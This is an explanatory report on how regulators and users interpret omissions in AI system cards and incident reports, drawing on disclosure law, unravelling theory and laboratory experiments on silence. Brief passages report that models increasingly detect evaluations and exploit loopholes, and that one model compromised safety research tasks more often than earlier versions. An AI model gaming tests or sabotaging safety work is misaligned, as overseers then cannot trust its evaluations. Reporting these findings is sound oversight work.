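# How regulators and users interpret omissions in AI system cards and incident reports

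## What system cards and incident reports are, and what counts as an omission

A system card is a document in which a developer publicly describes an AI model or system's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. An incident report tells a regulator or the public about a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, and usually comes from the developer. The author of either document is normally the company with the most to lose from bad news. An omission is any information a reader would want that the document does not contain, whatever the reason. This definition leaves out motive because readers can rarely determine it.

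### What goes into the two documents

System cards followed model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a structured description of a single trained model that covers its intended uses, its performance under different conditions and for different groups of people, its data, and its known limits. A system card covers a whole AI system, often several models working together, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

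Developers use the label "system card" loosely. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, described a product made of a fast model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between them and some smaller fallback models. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that the main tests covered only some of those parts. Anthropic's cards deal with a model, the safety tests on it and the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, starts its list of tests with those the company ran under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks. Cards do carry unwelcome news, sometimes on the first page. OpenAI (2026) opened the card for GPT-6 Astra by saying that the model had reached the level of cybersecurity capability the company labels "Critical".

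Incident reports are much shorter. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event arose from the developer's own internal use of a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a longer list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it includes the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and an analysis of root causes with the relevant inputs and outputs. Under the code, developers file in stages. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm, and the last within sixty days of the incident's resolution.

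### Who reads them

Nobody has settled whom system cards are for. In public comments to NTIA, the software company Hugging Face had a model's prospective user in mind, while the Association for Computing Machinery wanted experts and trained members of the community to be able to judge a model's effects. Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the "average person" could understand. One document will struggle to meet all these needs. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards, though important, were failing users and the people AI systems affect.

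The cards have since become very long. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, has 319 pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written for the forum LessWrong, a reviewer who goes through each major card as it appears admits to skipping parts of this one. OpenAI put the opening summary of the Astra card on its website as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), presumably for people who will never open the card itself. Most ordinary users probably learn what is in a card, if at all, from such a summary or from a journalist or blogger.

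A company about to buy an AI product has narrower questions, such as which version the developer tested and whether that is the version on offer. Outside evaluators read system cards to examine the developer's methods. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reported that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

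Incident reports to a regulator have far fewer readers. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in 2027, legislators get an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. The EU code similarly limits public access to safety documents. The regulator receives a full Model Report on each of the riskiest models, while the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Information missing from a public document may therefore have been disclosed to the regulator.

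### What the law now requires

Developers began publishing cards voluntarily, and in February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management as voluntary. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act applies the same two thresholds from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also uses these thresholds, and most of it takes effect on the same day, but its safety-framework and audit duties begin on January 1,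 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Developers may sign the EU code or show compliance another way, and the code's safety chapter concerns only models that pose "systemic risk".

The three state laws each require a short transparency report on every new model, but none requires a system card. A developer may put the required items in a card, and in these states anything else in the card is voluntary.

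### Omissions by what the reader can see

Some omissions leave no trace, but a marked redaction is the easiest kind to notice because the author has announced it. OpenAI did something similar in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where it said it would not give further details of the model's size, hardware, training computation or dataset construction.

An omission is nearly as visible when a developer names a test without giving its result. If the developer lists an evaluation of biological-weapons knowledge among those it carried out but gives no score, the reader knows which number to ask for.

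A missing topic is harder to notice, because the reader has to know from elsewhere to expect it. CAISS found that in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which can inflate its scores. CAISS could compare the card with earlier ones. Someone reading only this card would have had little reason to notice that the details were missing, especially since Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

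Sometimes a developer publishes all or part of a document late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it added a note that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and that the appendix now included Astra's results on the new versions. This is a mild case, because the late material supplemented a published card and OpenAI may not have had the new results at release. Still, anyone who adopted the model in its first nineteen days did so without them. Developers can also remove information from a card after publication. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected several errors two days after release. It also removed a footnote, which it described as no longer relevant, about the alignment properties of models under an earlier version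 of its safeguards. Readers of the current version can learn of the removal only from the changelog.

A developer may publish no document at all for a product. NTIA noted that, as of March 2024, Google had published a model card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, but nothing for Bard itself. This kind of gap is obvious if people know the product exists, but they may not know about a model that a developer uses only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about such use.

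Nobody can give a current example of an unreported event until it comes out some other way. Readers also have to know what counts as reportable, because the absence of a report means different things under different rules. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and no injury or catastrophe followed, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. Signatories of the EU code have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

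### Omissions by cause

The reader sees a gap and wants to know why it is there. At least five explanations are possible.

The developer may never have run the test. Testing takes money and staff time, and Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the benchmarks they want for internal models are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. A developer may also judge that an earlier test is enough. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic drew on its risk assessment of Fable 5, reasoning that Opus 5 was not the more capable model overall.

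A developer may also have run a test and still not know the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring score may be weak evidence. Developers are even more likely to lack answers in the first days after an incident. If information is unavailable at the time of reporting, the EU code requires the developer to record that explicitly.

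A third possibility is that the information is dangerous or commercially secret. Details of a safeguard can help someone get around it, and figures on how a company divides its computing power may reveal its research strategy to competitors. These reasons are serious, but they are also convenient because an outsider cannot easily check them. All three state laws permit redactions on such grounds.

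The fourth explanation, probably a common one, is that the author thought the matter unimportant. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing the footnote. Authors and readers can disagree in good faith about what matters, particularly when security researchers and hospital purchasing departments rely on the same card.

Finally, a developer may omit a result because it was bad. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, noting that a company could attract attention from regulators and the public by disclosing how little humans supervise its internal models. Developers don't always omit bad results, however. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. CAISS objected to the reassuring headline above that finding.

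The type of omission narrows the possible explanations a little. If a developer says it ran a test but gives no score, the reader can rule out the first explanation. A marked redaction usually comes with a stated reason, which the reader may or may not believe. A missing topic or document is consistent with all five explanations.

### NTIA's point about unknowns

In Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024), NTIA compared documents that several developers had published and found that they varied widely in breadth and depth. Real differences between the systems might explain some of this variation, but perhaps not all of it. If a card describes a model's architecture in detail but includes little about its training data, the reader cannot tell whether executives chose that emphasis or the system required it. NTIA concluded that such differences make it difficult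 to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

One of its examples shows how much a careful reader can infer from an omission. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67 percent from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta said only that the training data was a new mix of publicly available data and excluded data from its own products. Meta must have known what was in the mix, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. It may have wanted to keep the contents secret, thought few readers would care, or wanted to avoid trouble over them. A reader needs the earlier card to infer even this much.

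Using public comments and the documents themselves, NTIA showed that the cards of the time gave people a poor basis for telling one kind of gap from another. The agency did not test any readers, so its evidence does not show how people interpret those gaps.

Regulators and users have to decide what a gap in a system card or incident report means. If they treat every gap as a sign of bad news, which is called an adverse inference, they will misjudge honest developers who had nothing to report. But reading nothing into gaps gives developers a reason to keep quiet about bad results. This report examines what readers should conclude from a gap and what they actually conclude.

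## Theory: when silence should be read as bad news

The argument for reading an omission as bad news comes from economics. Between 1978 and 1981, economists worked out, for job markets, takeover bids and boxes of fruit, when a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Under those conditions, sellers disclose almost everything, even if no law requires it. But the conditions are strict, and once economists relaxed them, the meaning of silence became much less clear.

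In the basic model, a sender has some information and a receiver makes a judgement that depends on it. The sender wants the judgement to be as favourable as possible, and may stay silent but cannot lie. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. With a system card, the sender is the developer and the receiver is anyone who reads the card.

### The unravelling argument

If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. Sellers of better products then get less than their products are worth and may leave the market. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) considers what happens if a third party certifies quality instead. The best sellers get certified first, which lowers the average quality of the rest and gives the next-best sellers a reason to follow. Viscusi wrote that the process "unravels from the top down", and economists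 now call the argument unravelling.

Suppose there are five levels of quality, from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the sender's reward equals the receiver's estimate of the level. If every sender stays silent, the receiver can only guess the average, 3. Senders at levels 4 and 5 would do better by disclosing. The receiver can work this out, so it will lower its estimate for anyone still silent.

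| Round | Levels still silent | Their average | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

A sender at level 3 has no reason to disclose in the first round, because the receiver's estimate is already 3. Once levels 4 and 5 have disclosed, the estimate for silent senders falls below 3, so the level 3 sender gains by disclosing too. By the end only level 1 is silent, and a level 1 sender gets the same estimate either way. Because the rounds are only steps in an argument, a receiver who can follow it will go straight to the last row.

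Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied the argument to vague statements as well as silence. If a box can hold up to 100 apples and buyers know that the seller has counted them, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. In general, buyers should assume the lowest quality consistent with the seller's statement. Applied to a system card, this would mean that if a developer reports only that a model scored "below 50 percent" on a test of dangerous knowledge, readers should assume a score just under 50.

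Grossman focused mainly on a monopolist selling a new product to people who had never dealt with the firm and never would again, since such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. Even without experience of the seller, buyers can interpret its silence by asking what kind of seller would gain from saying so little. The result generalised an earlier one about bids for company shares in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980).

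*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesperson who can conceal any of their data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that missing data are as bad as they could be, and the salesperson then does best by disclosing everything relevant. Any seller can secure an accurate estimate by disclosing everything, so no seller will accept an estimate below the truth. Buyers who reason correctly make estimates that are right on average, so since none is too low, none can be too high either, and concealment gains the seller nothing.

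Milgrom had to rule out another possible outcome, in which buyers ignore every report and sellers, knowing this, report nothing useful. He did so by assuming that buyers act on relevant information once they have it. That assumption seems reasonable for a sales conversation but is less safe for a 319-page system card, because a developer has little reason to disclose results to people who will not read them.

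The unravelling argument is attractive to governments because, if it holds, voluntary disclosure can bring the same benefits as a mandate (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*). A government would only have to make sure that disclosure is cheap and that buyers can verify it.

### What the argument takes for granted

Unravelling happens only if the sender has the information and the receiver knows the sender has it. Disclosure has to be free, and the receiver has to be able to trust or check what is disclosed. The receiver must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and the sender must expect this.

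Grossman acknowledged that some of these assumptions are restrictive. A doctor could in principle explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient, but the explanation might take four years of medical school. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" in a few seconds, but nobody could verify it. For cases like this, Grossman proposed warranties. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. If the payment covers the whole loss, the buyer no longer needs to know the car's quality. Buyers will suspect a maker who offers less than full cover, just as they suspect a seller who leaves the label off a box of apples.

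### When disclosure costs something

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied what happens when disclosure has a downside, such as a certifier's fee or the harm from letting competitors see a secret.

The analysis is simpler if quality can be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, so that the average is 1/2. Disclosing reduces a sender's payoff by k, measured on the same scale. Senders with quality below some threshold t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so a rational receiver expects that quality from a silent sender. A sender at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing, which yields t − k, and by staying silent, which yields t/2, so t = 2k.

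With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of senders stay silent, and receivers correctly estimate their average quality at 0.1. With a cost of 0.5, nobody discloses. At moderate costs, silence is still bad news because silent senders are worse than the others, but it no longer implies the lowest possible quality. When the cost is 0.1, for example, senders with qualities of 0 and 0.19 both stay silent. A receiver who ignores the cost and assumes the worst will judge nearly all silent senders too harshly.

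### When the best senders can afford silence

Silence can even be good news. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) described "countersignalling", in which the strongest senders stay silent because others already vouch for them.

In a small example, senders are poor, fair or excellent, and worth 0, 0.5 or 1 to the receiver. Fair and excellent senders can both show a certificate, which proves only that the holder is not poor. The receiver also hears an outside opinion, which is always favourable for excellent senders, favourable 40% of the time for fair ones, and never favourable for poor ones.

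If only fair senders show the certificate, a receiver who sees one will estimate 0.5. If there is no certificate but the outside opinion is favourable, the sender must be excellent, and the estimate is 1. If there is no certificate and the opinion is unfavourable, the estimate is 0. Nobody then has a reason to change. A fair sender who hid the certificate would get 1 two times in five and otherwise 0, an average of 0.4 instead of 0.5. An excellent sender who showed it would get 0.5 instead of 1.

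The example works because the certificate is crude and receivers have an outside opinion they trust. If excellent senders could prove exactly how good they were, they would get 1 either way and gain nothing from silence. A famous surgeon does not need to hang a first-aid certificate on the wall, and an AI developer might leave a routine test out of a system card for much the same reason. This defence of silence is plausible only where outsiders have good evidence of their own. They tend to have plenty about a public model's general ability but much less about how a model behaves inside the company.

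### When the sender may have nothing to disclose

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can detect any withholding. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data a seller has vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, but left the idea for others to develop. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) developed a version of it to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings themselves. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended the model. In the model, the sender has evidence with probability p and otherwise has none, and senders without evidence cannot prove that they have none.

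Disclosure is free again and all receivers are rational. Of all senders, a share 1 − p have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share, p × t, have evidence but hide it because it puts them below the threshold t. Their average quality is t/2. A rational receiver weights the two averages by the size of each group:

belief about a silent sender = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

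A sender at the threshold does equally well by disclosing, so this belief must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, t is 1/3. A quarter of senders are silent because they have no evidence, and another quarter because their evidence is poor. Receivers estimate a silent sender's quality at 1/3, which is the correct average for all silent senders. But this underrates the senders who have no evidence, whose quality averages 1/2, and overrates those who are hiding poor evidence, whose quality averages 1/6.

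A small share of senders who have no evidence is enough to let many others conceal theirs. If p is the share of senders who have evidence, the share who stay silent is √(1 − p). When 99 percent have evidence, a tenth of all senders stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding something.

Jung and Kwon also found how concealment can come to light. Suppose a manager has evidence of 0.25 but stays silent because silence leaves investors with a belief of 1/3. If bad news from another source then lowers that belief to 0.15, the manager gains by disclosing 0.25, but doing so suggests that the manager already had the evidence. Readers of AI documents could look for the same pattern. If a developer publishes a test result only after outside researchers have reported a worse one, and the test clearly predates their report, the developer was probably holding it back.

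### When some receivers are naive

A naive receiver judges a silent sender as if silence carried no information. Eyster and Rabin (2005) built a general theory of such mistakes, called "cursed equilibrium", in which people underestimate how much other people's actions depend on what those people know.

To isolate the effect, let every sender have evidence and let disclosure be free. A share c of receivers is naive, and the sender wants the highest average belief across all receivers. Naive receivers put a silent sender at 1/2, the average of the whole population. The others know that only senders below the threshold are silent, and put the sender at t/2. At the threshold, the average of these beliefs equals what the sender would get by disclosing:

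t = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × t/2

which gives t = c/(1 + c). With no naive receivers the threshold is 0, and unravelling is complete. If a tenth of receivers are naive, the bottom eleventh of senders stay silent. If all of them are, the bottom half do.

The same formula applies if every reader is partly naive, giving weight c to the naive estimate and 1 − c to the correct one. The average belief therefore doesn't show whether a few readers are badly misled or many are slightly misled. The value of c also depends on whose opinion the sender cares about, so a developer worried mainly about an expert regulator faces a small c even if most of the public is naive.

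### The same threshold with and without deception

If half of receivers are naive, c is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. The threshold is also 1/3 when all receivers are rational and p is 0.75. In both cases, a sender with evidence discloses it if it is above 1/3 and hides it otherwise. The average belief about a silent sender is also 1/3 in both cases, but it is wrong only when half of receivers are naive.

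| | Half of receivers naive | Evidence with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with evidence hide it below | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of all senders who are silent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| True average quality of silent senders | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Average belief about silent senders | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The total amount of silence differs between the columns because the right-hand one includes senders with nothing to show, but an outsider who does not know p cannot use this difference. If p were 8/9, exactly a third of all senders would be silent, as in the naive case, and the receivers' belief of 1/4 would be correct.

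The number of omissions in system cards does not show whether receivers are being misled. A researcher would also need evidence about what the missing results were and what receivers believed about them. The remedy also depends on the type of receiver. Teaching people to be suspicious of silence would help naive receivers, but it would make rational receivers less accurate, because their average belief is already right. Rational receivers need a way to find out whether the sender has evidence.

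### Expecting more evidence

In the missing-evidence model, receivers should become more sceptical as p, the probability that the sender has evidence, rises. They rate a silent sender at about 0.33 when p is 0.75 and about 0.24 when p is 0.9. This rule is easy to state because the sender has either one piece of evidence or none. A real sender may have several kinds of evidence at once, which makes "more evidence" hard to define. Rappoport (2025) provided a definition in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* and proved that it captures exactly when receivers should be more sceptical.

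Rappoport treats each possible collection of evidence as a type of sender. One type can imitate another by leaving something out, as a prosecutor with a witness and DNA evidence can imitate a prosecutor with only a witness. Take two beliefs that a receiver might hold about the sender's type, f and g. Belief f expects more evidence than g if, whenever type t can imitate type t′,

f(t) × g(t′) ≥ f(t′) × g(t)

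The definition requires that moving from g to f never make the better-equipped type less likely relative to a type it can imitate. The extra evidence can be favourable or unfavourable. The definition does not restrict the relative likelihood of types that cannot imitate each other, so DNA evidence can become more or less likely relative to witness testimony.

Rappoport studied the equilibrium that is best for the receiver and proved that every type of sender does no better when the receiver expects more evidence, whatever the receiver's preferences. The converse also holds if the two beliefs being compared allow for the same set of types. If one belief is worse for the sender whatever the receiver's preferences, a receiver who holds it must expect more evidence. This fits what lawyers call the "CSI effect". Shelton, Kim and Barak found in 2009 that jurors who know more about forensics are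 less likely to convict on the same evidence.

A reader who expects more evidence on average does not always become more sceptical of silence. Suppose a reader thinks the probabilities that a developer has run zero, one or two tests are 20, 60 and 20 percent, then revises them to 20, 20 and 60 percent. The expected number of tests rises from 1 to 1.4. But if developers with one test tend to have a bad result, while those with two have results they are willing to publish, silence becomes less suspicious because the developers most likely to be hiding something are now rarer.

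Pieces of evidence can also undermine each other. In one of Rappoport's examples, a prosecutor may have a witness who was at the scene at about 8 am and perhaps another who was there at about 11. Either might have seen the defendant commit the crime, but if both say they did, the case fails, because the crime happened only once. A prosecutor with both statements would like to present only the first. Jurors suspect this, so a prosecutor who has just one helpful witness may do no better than a prosecutor with none. By analogy, a single good test result in a system card may deserve little credit if a second test that could have contradicted it was easy to run.

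Rappoport also considers senders who may be honest, in the sense that they disclose whatever they have. A strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks honesty is more likely. Together with the main result, this implies that readers should be more suspicious of a gap when an AI developer is known for thorough testing, and less suspicious when it is known for candour. A missing result from a company with a large evaluation team looks worse than one from a start-up with six employees, unless the large company has a history of publishing embarrassing results.

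A developer may still benefit from testing more, because some of the extra evidence will be worth showing. Rappoport's comparison doesn't rule this out, since it keeps the sender's actual evidence the same and changes only what the receiver expects. But the developer would always prefer that readers think it has less evidence than it does, which gives it a reason not to disclose which tests it ran.

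### How well a system card fits the assumptions

The probability p that the developer has the missing information depends on the item. A developer knows how much computing power and what data it used to train a model, so p is 1 for those facts. For a test of some unusual risk, p may be far lower, but it is nearly 1 if the card names the test. It therefore makes little sense to treat every omission in a card with the same suspicion.

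The reader also has to know that the information exists. When a card leaves out contamination, a reader who has never heard of it forms the same belief as a naive receiver, without making any reasoning error.

System cards probably depart furthest from the theory on verification. Milgrom conceded that the basic model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." No reader of a system card can check that statement. Published results can be hard to check too, as CAISS found with the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 benchmarks. If readers cannot tell an accurate score from an inflated one, a good developer cannot stand out by disclosing, and unravelling may never start. Grossman's warranty, under which the developer would accept full liability for certain kinds of harm, might help in some cases. It is hard to see this working for a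 catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

The simple cost model assumes that disclosure costs every sender the same amount, but the cost may depend on what the developer found. With dangerous capabilities, the details are most hazardous when the result is bad. An account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could be dangerous, while a report that the model failed is fairly safe to publish. The reader should therefore suspect a serious finding when a developer withholds details for safety reasons, even if the developer is entirely sincere.

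Readers also disagree about which results are good. Rappoport notes that unravelling can fail if senders differ in the direction they want to push the receiver. A high score on a hacking test may attract a security company and alarm a regulator. If such a score is missing, the reader may not know whether to suspect it was too high or too low.

Developers also publish a series of cards, whereas the basic models have a single disclosure. Jin and colleagues describe work by Grubb (2011) in which a firm withholds even favourable information because disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. Meta's vagueness about the data for Llama 2 stood out because its earlier card had been specific. Another developer could learn from this never to publish a data breakdown, even a harmless one.

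Theory alone cannot show whether receivers reason correctly about silence, but economists can test this in the laboratory, where they know what the sender is hiding. In Jin and colleagues' games, receivers were not sceptical enough of silence.

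## Laboratory experiments on complete silence

If unravelling works, only the worst senders stay silent. In 2021 Jin and colleagues published a direct test of this prediction. In their game, disclosure cost nothing, nobody could lie, and everyone knew that the sender had the information, so the usual innocent reasons for silence did not apply. Receivers still overestimated silent senders, and most attempts to correct them failed.

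### The secret-number game

Jin and colleagues brought 324 people, about 70 percent of them undergraduates, to a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School to play 45 rounds of a game. In each round the computer paired people anonymously and made one the sender and the other the receiver. It drew a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability and showed it only to the sender, who chose whether to report it. Reports were always accurate. If the sender didn't report the number, the message area on the receiver's screen stayed blank, and the instructions had explained that a blank meant the sender had decided not to report. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half.

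A receiver earned 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4 units, so receivers earned the most by guessing accurately. A sender earned 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4 units regardless of the number, so senders wanted receivers to guess high. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 units, and a guess of 1 lost them 29. Participants saw these payoffs in a table, so they did not have to calculate them.

The game had three versions. In the first, 114 people kept the same role throughout and received no feedback between rounds. In the second, 120 people also received no feedback, but the computer reassigned roles every round, so nearly everyone had soon played both. In the third, the remaining 90 people also switched roles, and after every round they saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

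| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
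| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Overestimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Senders with a 4 or a 5 nearly always reported their number. Theory predicts that every sender with a 2 will also report it, but without feedback more than half kept quiet. Keeping quiet was also more profitable for them, because the average guess after silence was above 2.

Senders did not behave as the theory says, so a receiver who always assumed the worst and guessed 1 would have been too harsh. Receivers should be judged against the average number that silent senders actually had. In the fixed-role version, silent senders had a 1 about 49 percent of the time, a 2 about 35 percent of the time and a higher number the remaining 16 percent, so the correct guess was the average, 1.73. A completely naive receiver would guess 3. The actual receivers guessed 2.24, about 60 percent of the way from the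 naive guess to the correct one. In terms of the earlier model of naive receivers, c was about 0.4 in both versions without feedback and about 0.16 with feedback.

Receivers treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was. They lost fairly little money as a result. Without feedback, they earned 10 to 13 percent less than the best possible guess would have earned them.

The result held when the researchers changed the setting. With ten secret numbers instead of five, 84 new participants guessed 3.42 on average after silence, when the true average was 2.62. In their online appendix, Jin and colleagues also report results for 212 people at New York University, who switched roles without feedback. These participants were more suspicious than the Harvard group, but they also hid more of the low numbers as senders, so the overestimate was almost the same, at 0.45.

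The figures in the table come from the 2018 working paper. The appendix to the 2021 article exactly repeats the figures for the role-switching version without feedback, and the main regression results also match. The 2018 abstract, however, described receivers in general as insufficiently sceptical. The 2021 abstract says that "many" receivers make this mistake, and only when they lack repeated feedback, which fits the numbers better.

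### What each side believed

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants how they thought the other side had played. Senders in the fixed-role version expected an average guess of 2.27 after silence, close to the actual 2.24. Receivers were less accurate. They knew that almost nobody reports a 1, but they thought only 27 percent of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42 percent had. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Someone who believes that many senders with a 2 or a 3 stay silent has less reason to take silence as a sign of a 1, and the receivers' guesses were largely consistent with these mistaken beliefs.

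When participants switched roles, many who looked shrewd as senders looked naive as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver has the harder problem. A sender with a 2 only has to predict whether the receiver will guess above 2, while a receiver who sees a blank has to imagine what a sender would have done with each of the five numbers and then infer which one was hidden.

Neither caution nor sympathy for the sender explains much of why receivers guessed high. A cautious person may prefer a middling guess because it avoids a very large error, but according to the appendix, the best unrounded guess in the fixed-role version is 1.62 for someone indifferent to risk and 1.67 for someone moderately averse to it. In the New York sessions, 26 people repeated an earlier guess with a computer standing in for the sender, so a low guess hurt nobody. If sympathy had been raising guesses,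 they should have fallen. They rose by 0.21, which is within the range of chance for so few people. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as a hint that receivers had been punishing silent senders a little.

### Remedies that failed, and one that worked

People are often careless in experiments because little money is at stake. To test whether this explained the losses, the researchers gave the fixed-role participants one more task at ten times the usual rate of pay. The computer played the other side by copying a decision that a real opponent had made earlier. Receivers' losses barely changed, falling from 10.5 to 9.3 percent of the best expected payoff. Senders' losses fell from 5.5 to 3.4 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Higher stakes made senders more careful, so the task was evidently sensitive to extra effort. Receivers' losses therefore do not seem to have come from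 a lack of effort.

Experience as the sender did not help either. Disclosure rates and guesses were nearly identical in the two versions without feedback, even though someone who has just hidden a 2 should suspect that the next blank screen also hides a low number.

More surprisingly, statistics did not improve participants' guesses. After round 45, participants in the role-switching versions saw a table of how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the correct guess exactly. They then played five more rounds. Among those who had played without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 before they saw the table and 2.17 afterwards, while the true average of the withheld numbers was about 1.6 both times.

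That finding is less certain than the others. The comparison covers only about a hundred silences on each side, and Jin, Luca and Martin first reported the opposite. They wrote in the abstract of their first draft, from April 2015, that telling receivers the disclosure rate for each quality score improved their inferences. They had removed that sentence by 2018. Published statistics may help some readers, but a regulator should not rely on this.

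Feedback after every round nearly eliminated receivers' overestimates after silence. Over the last 15 rounds of the feedback version, receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the sender stayed silent, and the true average was 1.46. In the fixed-role version over the same rounds, receivers guessed 2.18 on average, and the true average was 1.59. Senders responded to the receivers' greater skepticism. In the last five rounds with feedback, two thirds of senders with a 2 reported it, as did every sender with a 3.

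Jin and colleagues examined how receivers learned. Receivers who had guessed too high lowered their next guess by about 0.2 without feedback and by nearly 0.6 with it. Part of this could be extreme guesses drifting back towards the average, but the effect of feedback was just as large among receivers whose last guess had been between 2 and 3. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too low did not raise their next guess by any detectable amount.

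A receiver given a table of disclosure rates still has to work backwards from those rates to what a blank screen implies, which is the step that caused the trouble. Feedback makes that step unnecessary, because a receiver who repeatedly learns that a blank screen hid a 1 or a 2 can simply guess lower. The stated beliefs fit this reading. Even with feedback, receivers thought that 32 percent of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 50 percent had, and this was the largest such error in the three versions. They had learned what to guess without learning how senders behaved, so the lesson might well not carry over to a new kind of document.

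### Experiments with auctions

Some earlier experiments came closer to full unravelling. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) studied "blind bidding", in which buyers bid for items whose quality the seller has chosen not to reveal. Jin and colleagues report that both the prices and the quality of these items unravelled. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) found that disclosure in an experimental asset market also converged on the predicted full unravelling.

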